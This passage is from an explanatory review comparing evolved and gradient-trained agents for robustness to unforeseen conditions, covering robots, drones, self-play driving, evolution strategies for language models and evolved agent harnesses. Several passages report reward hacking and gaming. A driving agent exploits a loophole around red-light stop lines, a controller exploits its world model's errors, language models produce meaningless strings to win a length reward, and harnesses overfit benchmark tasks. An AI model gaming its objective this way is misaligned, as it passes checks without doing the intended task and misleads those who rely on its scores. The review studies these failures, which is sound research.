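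Invasive species therefore show that some organisms can flourish in places for which they did not evolve, but not that a typical organism can, let alone one released on its own. Sending one robot to a disaster site is more like releasing a single typical organism.

### What the filter costs

Evolution can continue even if most lineages end, just as a lineage can outlast most of its members. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 lineages face a series of similar disasters. Ten are robust, with a 90% chance of surviving each disaster, and 990 are fragile, with a 10% chance. On average, the numbers change as follows.

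| Disasters so far | Robust lineages left | Fragile lineages left | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 88% |

The filter works, but it needs three disasters and eliminates about 992 lineages. If all the lineages had been fragile, one would still have survived on average, with the same record, so survival is evidence of robustness only to the extent that lineages differ in robustness.

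The example also depends on the disasters having something in common. If the fourth is entirely different, the survivors may do no better than the lineages that died. The trilobites' long record of survival did not protect them from new predators. Lehman and colleagues can answer that the abilities that last are often general, such as caution towards anything unfamiliar or learning from a single painful experience. These would help in many kinds of disaster, though not all.

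Diversify-and-filter is seriously difficult to use in engineering because the makers of cars and medical robots, unlike biological evolution, have to avoid casualties. They could filter in a simulator, but then the only surprises would be those the simulator can produce.

One response is to put the variety inside each agent, so that selection can happen within its lifetime. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, which accepts the Knightian argument, gives the immune system as an example. The body recombines pieces of DNA partly at random to make many ways of recognising foreign substances, then selects those that work. It can thus learn to recognise substances that neither the individual nor its ancestors ever encountered. A behaviour repertoire resembles this on a small scale because selection removes gaits rather than whole robots, although a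 bad enough gait can still destroy the robot.

### An argument without an algorithm

Lehman and colleagues present no algorithm or experiment, and they do not recommend evolutionary algorithms as people normally use them. Most of these algorithms search for the best solution to a fixed problem, and competition within the whole population soon makes its members alike. They therefore lack the conditions that Lehman and colleagues believe make evolution robust. The swarm controllers in Brussels, for instance, were evolved with a fixed scoring rule and a fixed simulator, so their failures do not test diversify-and-filter, and similar successes would not either.

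Lehman and colleagues place more hope in artificial life, where simulated creatures compete for resources in a shared world, as in the programs Polyworld and Avida. But nobody has yet built such a world in which evolution keeps producing novelty for very long, and the researchers know of no study of whether the creatures cope with unforeseen events. Even creatures that did cope might be hard to put to practical use.

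For the nearer term, they suggest having a language model invent unusual situations and write them into a simulator. They concede that training on these would still be anticipate-and-train, with a model doing some of the anticipating. They also suggest evolving or training many different solutions to ordinary problems and discarding those that fail on rare test cases. But if people or language models choose the test cases, the tests are again limited to what they can anticipate.

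The proposal to use dated records avoids part of this problem. Competing language models would receive training data in the order people produced it, and later data would filter out the models that were poorly prepared for it. The surprises would be real events, and nobody would be harmed when a model failed. However, history contains a limited number of shocks, and a method that researchers repeatedly tune against the same ones could overfit them.

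The theory is also hard to falsify. Once someone has described an unforeseen event well enough to test it, a sceptic can say that it was foreseeable. If an agent passes the test, a supporter can say that the event was not truly new. Lehman and colleagues admit that measuring robustness to the unanticipated seems paradoxical and that a formal definition may be impossible. However, they treat a task as effectively an unknown unknown for a model if the model's training contained little that resembles it. This version is easier to test because the test writers can know the conditions in advance while the agent and its developers do not.

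### Foreign roads and unfamiliar puzzles

Lehman and colleagues' best-known example is a self-driving car that has trained only in the United States and has to drive in Britain with no further training. They call this exceedingly ambitious, whereas people regularly manage it, if with some discomfort. But British traffic is not a case of Knightian uncertainty, because everyone, including visiting drivers, knows in advance that it keeps to the left.

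A company can therefore collect British data before it launches there. If its cars then drive well, anticipate-and-train has worked for a change that was easy to anticipate. The amount of local data they needed would be a useful measure of how well their driving skills carry over, but not of how they cope with surprises. Another of the researchers' examples, a trailer carrying traffic lights, is closer to a surprise. A human driver sees at once that the lights are cargo, but a car that has learned to obey traffic lights may not. Once engineers have heard of this case, though, it is no longer unforeseen, and they can add it to the training data.

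Lehman and colleagues also cite the ARC puzzles, which François Chollet designed to test whether a system can acquire skills that its training data hardly covers. Early in 2025 they wrote that language models had failed at these puzzles until recently, and they called the failures of current models a moving target. They also cite Chollet's 2024 report of a breakthrough score by OpenAI's o3 model.

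Such progress weakens the claim that anticipate-and-train systems cannot handle tasks unlike those in their training data. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen events, because developers know that the benchmark exists and what kind of problem it contains, even though the individual puzzles may be new to the model. Higher scores from newer models show that developers have improved their systems, not that one deployed system has coped with a changing world. On the benchmark, a failed attempt only lowers the score, and it does not matter if every copy of the model makes the same mistake.

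## The view that broad gradient training makes evolution unnecessary

Sceptics about evolution need only show that gradient training on a wide range of conditions produces agents at least as robust as evolved ones, with less compute, even if those agents can't handle every surprise. As evidence, they can cite walking robots, racing drones and simulated cars, as well as the rising scores on the ARC puzzles.

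### Why breadth might be enough

The argument starts from the idea behind domain randomisation, that widening the range of training conditions makes more of what an agent meets after deployment resemble something in its training. This holds whichever algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters. If the algorithm makes no difference to robustness, designers should pick the one that learns the most from varied experience with a given amount of computation. For a large neural network this is usually a gradient method, because evolution tends to need many more trials.

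*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures the effect of broad training on simulated cars. The cars learned by self-play, in which an agent trains among copies of itself, and the number of training maps varied. They then drove among cars that followed a standard rule-based model.

| Training maps | At-fault collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
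| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training on 100 maps cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, but training on 1,000 maps without human data lowered it much further. The rate levelled off above 10,000 maps, so more variety of the same kind eventually stops helping.

### Robots that walk on unfamiliar ground

The best-documented transfers to real hardware come from legged robots. In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the gradient method PPO to train a controller for the AgiBot X2, a humanoid robot. They ran 4,096 simulated copies of the robot on a single graphics card, over slopes, stairs, scattered obstacles, gaps and platforms that got harder as the robots improved. The gaps in training were up to 80 centimetres wide and the platforms up to 40 centimetres high. The researchers then put the controller on the real robot with no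 further training.

Three other projects tested their robots in a similar way. *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) used the Noetix E1 humanoid, *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) used the Unitree G1 humanoid, and *LoComposition* (2026) used the four-legged Unitree Go2.

| Robot | Test on the real robot | Successes |
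|---|---|---|
| AgiBot X2 | Stairs, 80 cm gap, 40 cm platform | 79 of 80 |
| AgiBot X2 | 90 cm gap, wider than any in training | 17 of 20 |
| AgiBot X2 | 45 cm platform, higher than any in training | 19 of 20 |
| Noetix E1 | Single obstacles | 29 of 30 |
| Noetix E1 | Several obstacles in a row | 4 of 5 |
| Noetix E1 | Obstacle heights 1–3 cm outside the training range | 13 of 15 |
| Unitree G1 | Stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams | 37 of 40 |
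| Unitree Go2 | Two courses of ramps and platforms | 9 of 10 |

The AgiBot also walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a reset or a misstep. It crossed perforated flooring, forklift pallets and a slippery trolley, none of which were in its training, although Yu and colleagues give no success rates for these.

These results are much better than those of the early evolved gaits, but the new conditions were fairly mild. The gap and the platform were each 12.5% larger than the largest in training. There were also few trials, and a robot that falls on one staircase in twenty still has a 36% chance of climbing twenty in a row.

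Reflections in strong sunlight can still distort the AgiBot's view of the ground, and the G1 controller hasn't been tested on rough ground outdoors. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid trained with ordinary domain randomisation fell on a soft gym mat six centimetres thick, whichever training run produced its controller. Controllers trained with disturbances to the joint torques crossed the mat every time, so the kind of variation used in training made the difference in this test.

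Gradient-trained controllers can also differ greatly in how much performance they lose between simulation and the real world. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compares two versions of a humanoid's stair controller, one trained with a method for detecting the edges of steps and one without. Both succeeded in at least 99.8% of simulated trials. On real stairs, the version trained with edge detection succeeded in all 20 trials, while the other succeeded in 8 of 10 going up and 6 of 10 going down.

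These results also did not come from broad training alone. Yu and colleagues rewarded their robot for placing its feet on well-supported ground, gave it examples of natural movement, and built left-right symmetry into its training. In simulation, removing the guidance on where to step reduced its success the most. The Go2 succeeded 9 times in 10 with a controller trained to save energy, and 3 times in 10 without that part of the reward. As with Chocolate's modules, it is hard to tell how much of the robustness came from the designers' knowledge.

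### Racing drones and moving objects

In drone racing, a gradient-trained controller has to fly close to the limits of its hardware, so even a small reality gap can cause a crash. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the rules allowed a single onboard camera and no outside help. *SkyDreamer* (2025) credits the drone with the first champion-level victory in an externally organised competition, two years after another autonomous drone first beat human champions.

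The test conditions in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed most of the difficulty of seeing where to fly, because 42 motion-capture cameras tracked the drones' positions up to 400 times a second. *On Your Own* (2025) still lists reliable position estimates at extreme speed, races with several drones, and better transfer from simulation among open problems.

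Some drones have learned using a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. In the Doom experiment, a controller trained inside such a model exploited the model's errors, so success in reality is a demanding test. *Dream to Fly* (2025) reports flights by a real drone that received computer-generated pictures instead of camera images, so the flights tested the controller on real aerodynamics but not on real vision. In *SkyDreamer*, the network ran on the drone's own computer and also had to cope with differences between simulated and real images. The Unitree G1 in the table also used a world model, which supplied predictions to a controller trained with PPO.

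The choice of opponents can matter as much as variation in the physics. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained some drones alone, with a reward for progress along the track, and others against rivals, with a reward for winning. Both groups used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. The drones trained against rivals transferred more reliably to real flight. This supports the main idea behind co-evolution, although the drones were trained with a gradient method.

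Handling objects remains harder than walking. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), robots controlled by GR00T N1.7, a large pre-trained robot model, had to walk to a table and move an object. After fine-tuning on 100 simulated examples, the model completed 43% of tasks in the standard setting, about as many as after fine-tuning on 100 real demonstrations. *Zero-HLM* then changed the starting position of the robot and the positions of the table, the object and its goal. A version fine-tuned on 800 simulated examples that were more varied succeeded in 69% of these trials but still failed in almost a third, while the version fine-tuned on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 23%. The simulated version had eight times as many examples, but simulation is attractive mainly because examples are easy to produce.

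### Driving learned wholly by self-play

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took the argument for scale furthest in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each a destination. One network of six million parameters controls them all. The road users differ in size and in how heavily the reward penalises faults such as collisions or running red lights. Most drive sensibly, but a few will drive against the traffic. Since a car can't see the other drivers' settings, it has to learn to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

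PPO trained the network on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, or about 9,500 years, without any human examples. The run took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and, at the researchers' stated rate, cost less than $8,000. The network then outperformed the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks although, unlike them, it had not been built for a specific benchmark. On one of the three, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged only five of the collisions both avoidable and the network's fault.

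All of these tests were simulated, though to different degrees:

- CARLA uses invented roads and scripted events. Gigaflow had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so the roads were not entirely new.
- nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, which include gaps and errors in the sensor data. But the tested car moves in a simulator, rule-based programs control the other cars, and each scenario lasts only 8 to 14 seconds.
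- The most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from Gigaflow itself. For this test the researchers reduced the random noise and set every driver to put safety first.

The network also received the positions of nearby cars directly, rather than having to find them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that nobody can claim real-world success until such a network has been transferred to the physical world.

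Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build on this work in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained networks by self-play on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. On CARLA's standard test routes, their two networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The two networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had far less experience (57 and 630 years), so their lower scores might be evidence that scale matters.

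Broader training clearly helped in one respect, since the networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues varied the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. Other failures had little to do with how broad the training was. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations, and in about 16% the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, which covered only its own lane. Training on more maps would not remove this loophole if every map had the same flaw. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA's definition of running a red light differs from the one used in the training reward.

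### Why evolution strategies prefer flat peaks

If training on a broad range of conditions accounts for most of an agent's robustness, evolution is worth using only if it adds something that broad training does not. One candidate is a bias toward solutions that still work when their parameters change slightly. An evolution strategy has this bias because it scores many parameter settings around the current one.

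Let F(θ) be the fitness of a controller with parameters θ. The evolution strategy tests θ + σε, where ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. It then moves θ to increase the average, E[F(θ + σε)]. For small changes,

F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ gᵀε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε,

where g is the slope of F at θ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which measure curvature. The slope term averages to zero because ε does. In the last term, products of different random numbers also average to zero, while each squared number averages to 1. This leaves the sum of H's diagonal entries, its trace:

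E[F(θ + σε)] ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) · tr H(θ).

The curvature is negative at a peak, so the second term penalizes sharpness. Here are two peaks in a search with one parameter and σ = 1.

| Peak | Height | Curvature | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10 | −8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Flat | 9 | −1 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 |

The evolution strategy favors the flat peak, whereas selecting by height alone favors the sharp one. If σ were below about 0.53, the evolution strategy would also favor the sharp peak.

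Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested this on a simulated humanoid whose network had about 167,000 connections. They took ten networks each from an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm (which selects and mutates individual networks) and the gradient method TRPO. All the networks walked about equally well. The researchers made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each and compared the copies' median score with the original's. The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

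The genetic algorithm came last, even though it is also evolutionary. Averaging over large parameter changes seems to be what matters, and a gradient method could also do that by adding noise to its parameters. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) lends this some support by sketching a proof that, with a large enough population, an evolution strategy makes the same update as finite differences, a standard way of estimating a slope from nearby points. The proof assumes that both use the same perturbations, whereas Lehman and colleagues contrast the evolution strategy with finite differences that use tiny ones.

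Robustness to parameter changes also differs from robustness to a changed environment. If F(θ, e) is the fitness in environment e, the evolution strategy averages F over different values of θ but keeps e fixed, so the average contains no information about other environments. Flatness helps when a change in the world acts like a change in the parameters. For example, a motor that delivers 10% less force acts much like one with weaker connections to it. In the earlier example, a shift of 1 in the parameter would leave the sharp peak's controller with 6 points and the flat peak's with 8.5. But if the floor turns to ice and only crawling works, both walking controllers may score zero, however flat their peaks. Lehman and colleagues left open whether the two kinds of robustness tend to occur together.

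### Evolved and gradient-trained agents under changed conditions

Few studies directly compare evolution with gradient training in changed environments, and those that do rarely isolate the optimiser. In the experiment with shortened shins, for example, the evolved networks that beat PPO on new bodies were also plastic. *Survival of the Fittest* (Paul and Deshmukh, 2024) compared ways of retraining an agent after a drastic change in its environment. Its proposed method, which borrows its update from evolutionary game theory, beat PPO and two other gradient-trained methods in many path-finding tasks. This result is evidence about recovery, because the agent trains again in the new environment.

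Gradient methods also differ in robustness. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DQN, A2C and PPO under the same changes. DQN recovered best when the environment's dynamics changed, while PPO lost the least performance when the agent's observations changed. The strong claim that broad training produces robustness whatever the optimiser is therefore too strong, even though the comparison includes no evolutionary algorithm.

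### Evolution strategies for language models

The largest recent comparisons come from language models. Developers usually fine-tune these models with PPO or with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead used an evolution strategy to adjust all of a model's parameters, which number in the billions for the larger models. Each round needed only 30 randomly changed copies of the model.

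The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Every method used the same number of training evaluations. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by each of three of the seven models tested. The GRPO figures are from the better of two settings.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
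| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did better than the gradient methods on all seven models, although it used one set of training settings and the researchers tuned the gradient methods separately for each model. In a second test, they rewarded a model only for giving short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The evolution strategy never did this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick that works for one exact setting of the parameters usually fails for nearby settings, so its average score is low. This is the flat-peak argument again, and they say their explanation still lacks direct evidence.

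*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes the size of the advantage. In experiments with two small models, the evolution strategy came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but did not significantly outperform it on Countdown. The paper also finds that evolution strategies make models lose existing abilities. Qiu and colleagues had expected little forgetting, because their models' answers stayed statistically close to those of the original. They measured this after training the models to give short answers, so the findings may differ because the tasks did.

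*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports another possible benefit of evolution strategies, that they make a model more likely to find a correct solution to a mathematical problem in at least one of several attempts. A wider range of solutions might help with unfamiliar problems, but most of this work trains and tests a model on the same kind of task. Forgetting and exploited scores are relevant to robustness, but neither shows how a model copes with conditions it was not trained for.

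### What gradients cannot easily search

Supporters of evolution can accept that gradients are usually better for adjusting a large fixed network and still argue that robustness depends on other choices. Someone had to decide which maps Gigaflow would use, what its reward would penalise and what its cars could observe. Evolution can search over such choices even where no gradient exists, as when a robot must have either four legs or five, or when replacing a line in a program can change its behaviour abruptly.

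The hybrids in earlier sections already divide the work this way. Evolution produced the bodies in Buchanan and colleagues' project, the learning rules in Najarro and Risi's networks, the levels in ACCEL and the programs in COvolve, and some kind of learning did the rest. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) concludes that evolution can also compete with gradient methods at producing collections of policies that do the same task in different ways.

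Work on hybrids has not shown that evolution is necessary in all these roles. Rutherford and colleagues' learnability method beat ACCEL without evolving any levels, and it is unclear from Leung and colleagues' experiments whether evolved plasticity works better than domain randomisation. The case for evolution is stronger for bodies and program code, where small changes often do not have the smooth effects that gradient methods need.

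## How far robustness reaches beyond the conditions evolved on

Supporters of every view can point to agents that coped with conditions they had not evolved in. They disagree about how different the conditions can be before an agent fails.

Researchers who vary the simulator expect a controller to work throughout its training range and a little way beyond. Sceptics about evolution expect the same, whichever algorithm trained the controller. The Brussels group expects a controller made of a few well-simulated behaviours to lose less performance than a neural network when conditions shift, although it can do only what its modules allow. Advocates of co-evolution think that harder challenges prepare agents for a wider range of new ones, as they seem to have done for the Core War programs. Those who favour adaptation expect fixed agents to fail first, and can cite the evolved plastic network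 that kept a gecko-like robot walking with two legs locked. Lehman and colleagues predict that all of these agents will eventually fail in a situation unlike any their designers anticipated.

### Environments left out of training

In the mildest kind of test, researchers hold out some environments of the same kind as those used in training. Ogbodo, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agent-Based Test Support Systems*, trained an agent to place five vibration sensors on a steel plate clamped at one end. The best positions depend on which of the plate's natural patterns of vibration, or modes, the engineers want to measure. The researchers made 15 environments from five modes, one for each single mode and one for each run of consecutive modes, such as modes 2 to 4. They trained the agent on 11 of these, chosen at random. They used PPO to train the agent and ACCEL to evolve the training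 levels by moving a sensor's starting position.

In three of the four remaining environments, the agent placed the sensors better on average than a standard method. It did worse only on mode 5, where it scored 2.12 against the standard method's 3.73. Ogbodo and colleagues explain that the sensors measure movement in only one direction and mode 5 moves the plate in another. But the standard method used the same sensors, so this can't be the whole explanation.

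In an appendix, they add that the agent generalised much worse when its training covered less than about 75% of the environments. This figure is too rough to serve as a general rule, because each of the 15 environments accounts for almost 7% of the total. Each mode appeared somewhere in the agent's training, so the new environments only recombined familiar modes, much like the shared sub-goals that helped evolved circuits adapt. It therefore also matters which environments are missing. Leaving out any five would have reduced coverage to 67%, but leaving out the five that contain mode 5 would also have removed that mode from training, while a different five could have left every mode present. Outside the laboratory, nobody can list all the environments an agent might meet, so the percentage covered can't be calculated.

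### Parameters beyond their range

Physical parameters can also go beyond the values used in development. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with controllers for a balancing pole and three simulated walking or running robots. The method evolves the reward, and PPO trains the controllers. It is for developers who can watch an agent closely in one simulator but receive only a total score from others, for example because a client's network is private.

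The reward used in training is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward, φ lists the agent's observations and actions, and ν is a list of weights. The evolution strategy CMA-ES proposes 60 versions of ν in each round. For each version, PPO trains a copy of the current controller in a simulator with default physics. The copies then earn ordinary scores in 25 other simulators, where two physical parameters vary between 0.1 and 3 times their default values. The parameters are body mass and floor friction for the three robots, and mass and gravity for the pole. CMA-ES then updates ν, and the best controller becomes the starting point for the next round. The controllers therefore train only with default physics, but selection favours those that also work elsewhere in the range.

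The researchers first tested the finished controllers in 100 new simulators from the same range. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Task | Trained on default physics | Domain randomisation | Evolved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pole | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but with only five runs per method, none could have been. The corrected threshold was 0.00625, and the smallest possible p-value was 2/252, or about 0.0079, which occurs when every run of one method beats every run of the other. Every run with the evolved reward did beat every run with default training on both the pole and Hopper.

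The difference in computation is a more serious problem for the comparison. A full search trains 6,000 controllers for a total of about 490 million steps, while domain randomisation used 50 million. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many controllers may account for some of the gain. Running the same search with the reward unchanged would have shown how much the evolved reward contributed, but they did not do this.

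The researchers then tested the controllers on a grid of 15 values for each parameter, from 0.1 to 4.5 times the default. When only one parameter exceeded three times its default, scores stayed high on most tasks, but they fell sharply when both did. The researchers conclude that their method works under one extreme change but less well under several at once.

They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that a single shift can leave the parameters' combined effect within the familiar range, while a joint shift takes it outside. For example, the pole's weight is its mass multiplied by gravity, so within the original range it can reach 3 × 3 = 9 times its default value. If the mass rises to 4.5 times its default while gravity stays the same, the weight is still within that range. If both parameters exceed 3 times their defaults, the weight is always more than 9 times its default, and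 it reaches about 20 times in the far corner of the grid.

A controller also has limited reserves. If a robot has 10 units of motor force to spare, and a heavier body and a stickier floor each use 6, it can cope with either change but not both. Perhaps no controller could do well in the far corner of the grid. We can't tell from the published scores whether the task is impossible or the controller is poor. Telling them apart would require a measure of regret.

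Deployed agents are likely to face joint shifts, in which several conditions differ from the simulator at once. If ten independent parameters each have a 90% chance of staying within the range used in evolution, there is only a 35% chance that all ten do, and a 26% chance that two or more fall outside it. Tests that change one parameter at a time will miss cases where several shift together.

### Changed rules

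Behaviour that was right can become wrong when the rules change. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) studied this in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, using existing strategies for two games, which they did not evolve or retrain.

In the first game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the study's standard version, each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Kejriwal and colleagues changed these payoffs in 20 ways and had 30 strategies play one another for 100 rounds under each version.

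They measured the impact of a change as

Impact = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ |A⁺(i, m) − A⁻(i, m)|,

where n is the number of strategies, the sum covers every pair of different strategies, and A⁻(i, m) and A⁺(i, m) are strategy i's scores against strategy m before and after the change. Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no impact, because the best choices stayed the same. Several changes that reversed the order of the payoffs had a large impact. Averaged over the 20 changes, the scores of 27 of the 30 strategies differed significantly from their normal scores.

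Scores varied most for strategies that always cooperate or always defect. They varied very little for Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, but this doesn't mean it played the new games well. The two players' scores always add up to 1, so they measure only who did better, and copying keeps Tit-for-Tat nearly level with its opponent under most payoffs. In one altered game, mutual defection earns each player 6 points and cooperating with a defector earns 10. Against a constant defector, Tit-for-Tat defects from the second round on and earns 6 points a round when it could earn 10, a loss that doesn't appear in its relative score.

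The second game was poker, with ten simple strategies and five rule changes. Swapping the players' cards before the showdown had the largest impact, about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The random strategy had the highest average score across the changes, partly because new card rankings can't mislead a player that ignores its cards. The other strategies were also weak under normal rules, where one of the two most elaborate ended up with only 24% of the money against the random player. These experiments show that a change in incentives can disrupt hand-written strategies. Evolved strategies could have the same problem if they were selected under only one set of payoffs, but the researchers tested only hand-written ones.

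### What evolves around a language model

Researchers now test language-model agents on new tasks in much the same way. They often evolve the agent's harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Gao and colleagues write an agent system as

Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}),

where Γ is the control flow, ψᵢ are the language models, Cᵢ their prompts and memories, and Wᵢ their tools. Harness evolution leaves ψᵢ alone and revises the rest. For example, it might add an instruction to check that an output file exists, or code that stops a command after ten minutes.

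A harness can overfit a benchmark because text and code can contain any number of special cases. The training score rises when the search adds an instruction that helps with many tasks, such as checking the output file, but also when it adds one that may help with only a single task, such as putting the answer in column C. Many benchmarks also contain fewer than 100 tasks, and an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A search that tries many edits will therefore keep some that scored well by chance, just as a search in a simulator keeps controllers that benefit from the simulator's errors.

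*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports that harnesses in early trial runs collected patterns that held only for individual tasks. Xu then limited how many lines each round could add. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which frequent updates failed to improve performance on held-out tasks and small, noisy evaluations let spurious gains through.

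### New tasks of a familiar kind

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, evolved a population of harnesses for Monet, an agent made by the software company Salesforce. A language model proposes an addition to an existing harness, and the system compares the new version with its parent. If Δₜ is the change in success rate on task t, the new version passes the first check when

Σ Δₜ > 0 and Σ max(−Δₜ, 0) ≤ δ.

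An offspring must improve on its parent overall, and its losses on individual tasks must not add up to more than a tolerance δ. Suppose its success rate falls from 100% to 80% on one task and rises from 0% to 60% on another. The total change is +0.4 and the losses are 0.2, so the offspring passes if δ is at least 0.2. It must then repeat its success in further runs before it can have offspring. The system also archives the other variants and tries to merge variants that solve different tasks.

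One test used TerminalWorld, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. DarwinX evolved the harness on 94 tasks, and the researchers gave it one attempt at each of 41 others. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the evolved harness solved 28 of the 41 tasks (68%), and the original harness solved 25 (61%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the evolved harness is roughly 53–80%, and the original's 61% falls well within it. With GPT-5.5, the evolved harness solved 23 tasks and the original solved 20.

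Meanwhile, the score on the training tasks used for selection had risen by about 50 points, to 100%, compared with a gain of 7 points on new tasks from the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues call this overfitting and argue that the population limited its effects. As evidence, they report that four specialised variants solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the held-out tasks, fewer than the merged harness. However, the merged harness solved only one more task than the best variant, and the four averaged 25.5, barely more than the original harness.

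A second test gave a much larger gain. DarwinX evolved Monet's harness for using a web browser on 300 invented tasks, with a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on 1,260 official tasks from the benchmark WebArena-Infinity, which a program checks. Success rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, too large an increase to be luck. But Monet was originally a coding agent and began with a poor browser harness. Another harness, Browser Use, solved 86.1% with the same model, so most of Monet's gain only brought it up to the level of an existing harness. The test used new tasks and a new scoring method, but it covered the same ten web applications as the training tasks, which the researchers had generated from descriptions of those applications.

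SimplEvo, the method of Yao and colleagues, uses GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to steer a robot directly from camera images. The model first writes a list of a task's stages from one demonstration. After each practice episode, it rewrites a second text with lessons on how to do the task, tell when it is finished and recover from mistakes. There is no population, and each new version replaces the last without having to perform better. After up to 15 episodes per task, both texts stay fixed.

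The researchers tested it on EBench, a benchmark for a simulated two-armed robot. Fifteen of the tasks included both object layouts that the robot had practised on and new ones.

| Version | Success on practised layouts | Success on new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lessons | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| With the lessons | 83.1% | 87.5% |

The new layouts were probably not easier, since the robot did worse on them without the lessons. It was not simply replaying old movements either, since in a typical successful episode on a new layout, only about 11% of the positions it moved to were within a centimetre of one recorded in its notes. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, it succeeded in 52% of trials both in standard scenes and in scenes with random changes to the background, lighting, objects and clutter. However, its practice had included random changes too, so those scenes were new but varied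 in familiar ways. In both benchmarks, the robot had practised every task it was tested on.

The lessons helped other language models as well. They raised the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 24% to 54% in one set of EBench trials, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 1% to 13%. DeepSeek's model often failed to close the gripper tightly enough when lifting an object. GPT-6 Astra almost always closed it fully, so it never wrote this down in its notes. Lessons based on one agent's mistakes may therefore leave out what a different agent needs to know.

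### New kinds of task

A new layout or terminal task may need only skills that the agent has already practised. Xu went further and tested an evolved harness on whole benchmarks that had played no part in its evolution. The harness began as a 49-line program. In each of five rounds, a language model attempted 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, then read the records and rewrote the harness it was running on. The new version replaced the old one if it ran properly and kept to the limit on new lines. Xu did not keep a population of harnesses or require each version to score better than the last.

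The harness that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote scored about 5 points higher than the original on held-out tasks from the five training benchmarks. Xu then compared this new harness with the original and with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, on five other benchmarks.

| New benchmark | Original harness | Evolved harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSWE | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
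| BrowseComp-Plus | 34.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
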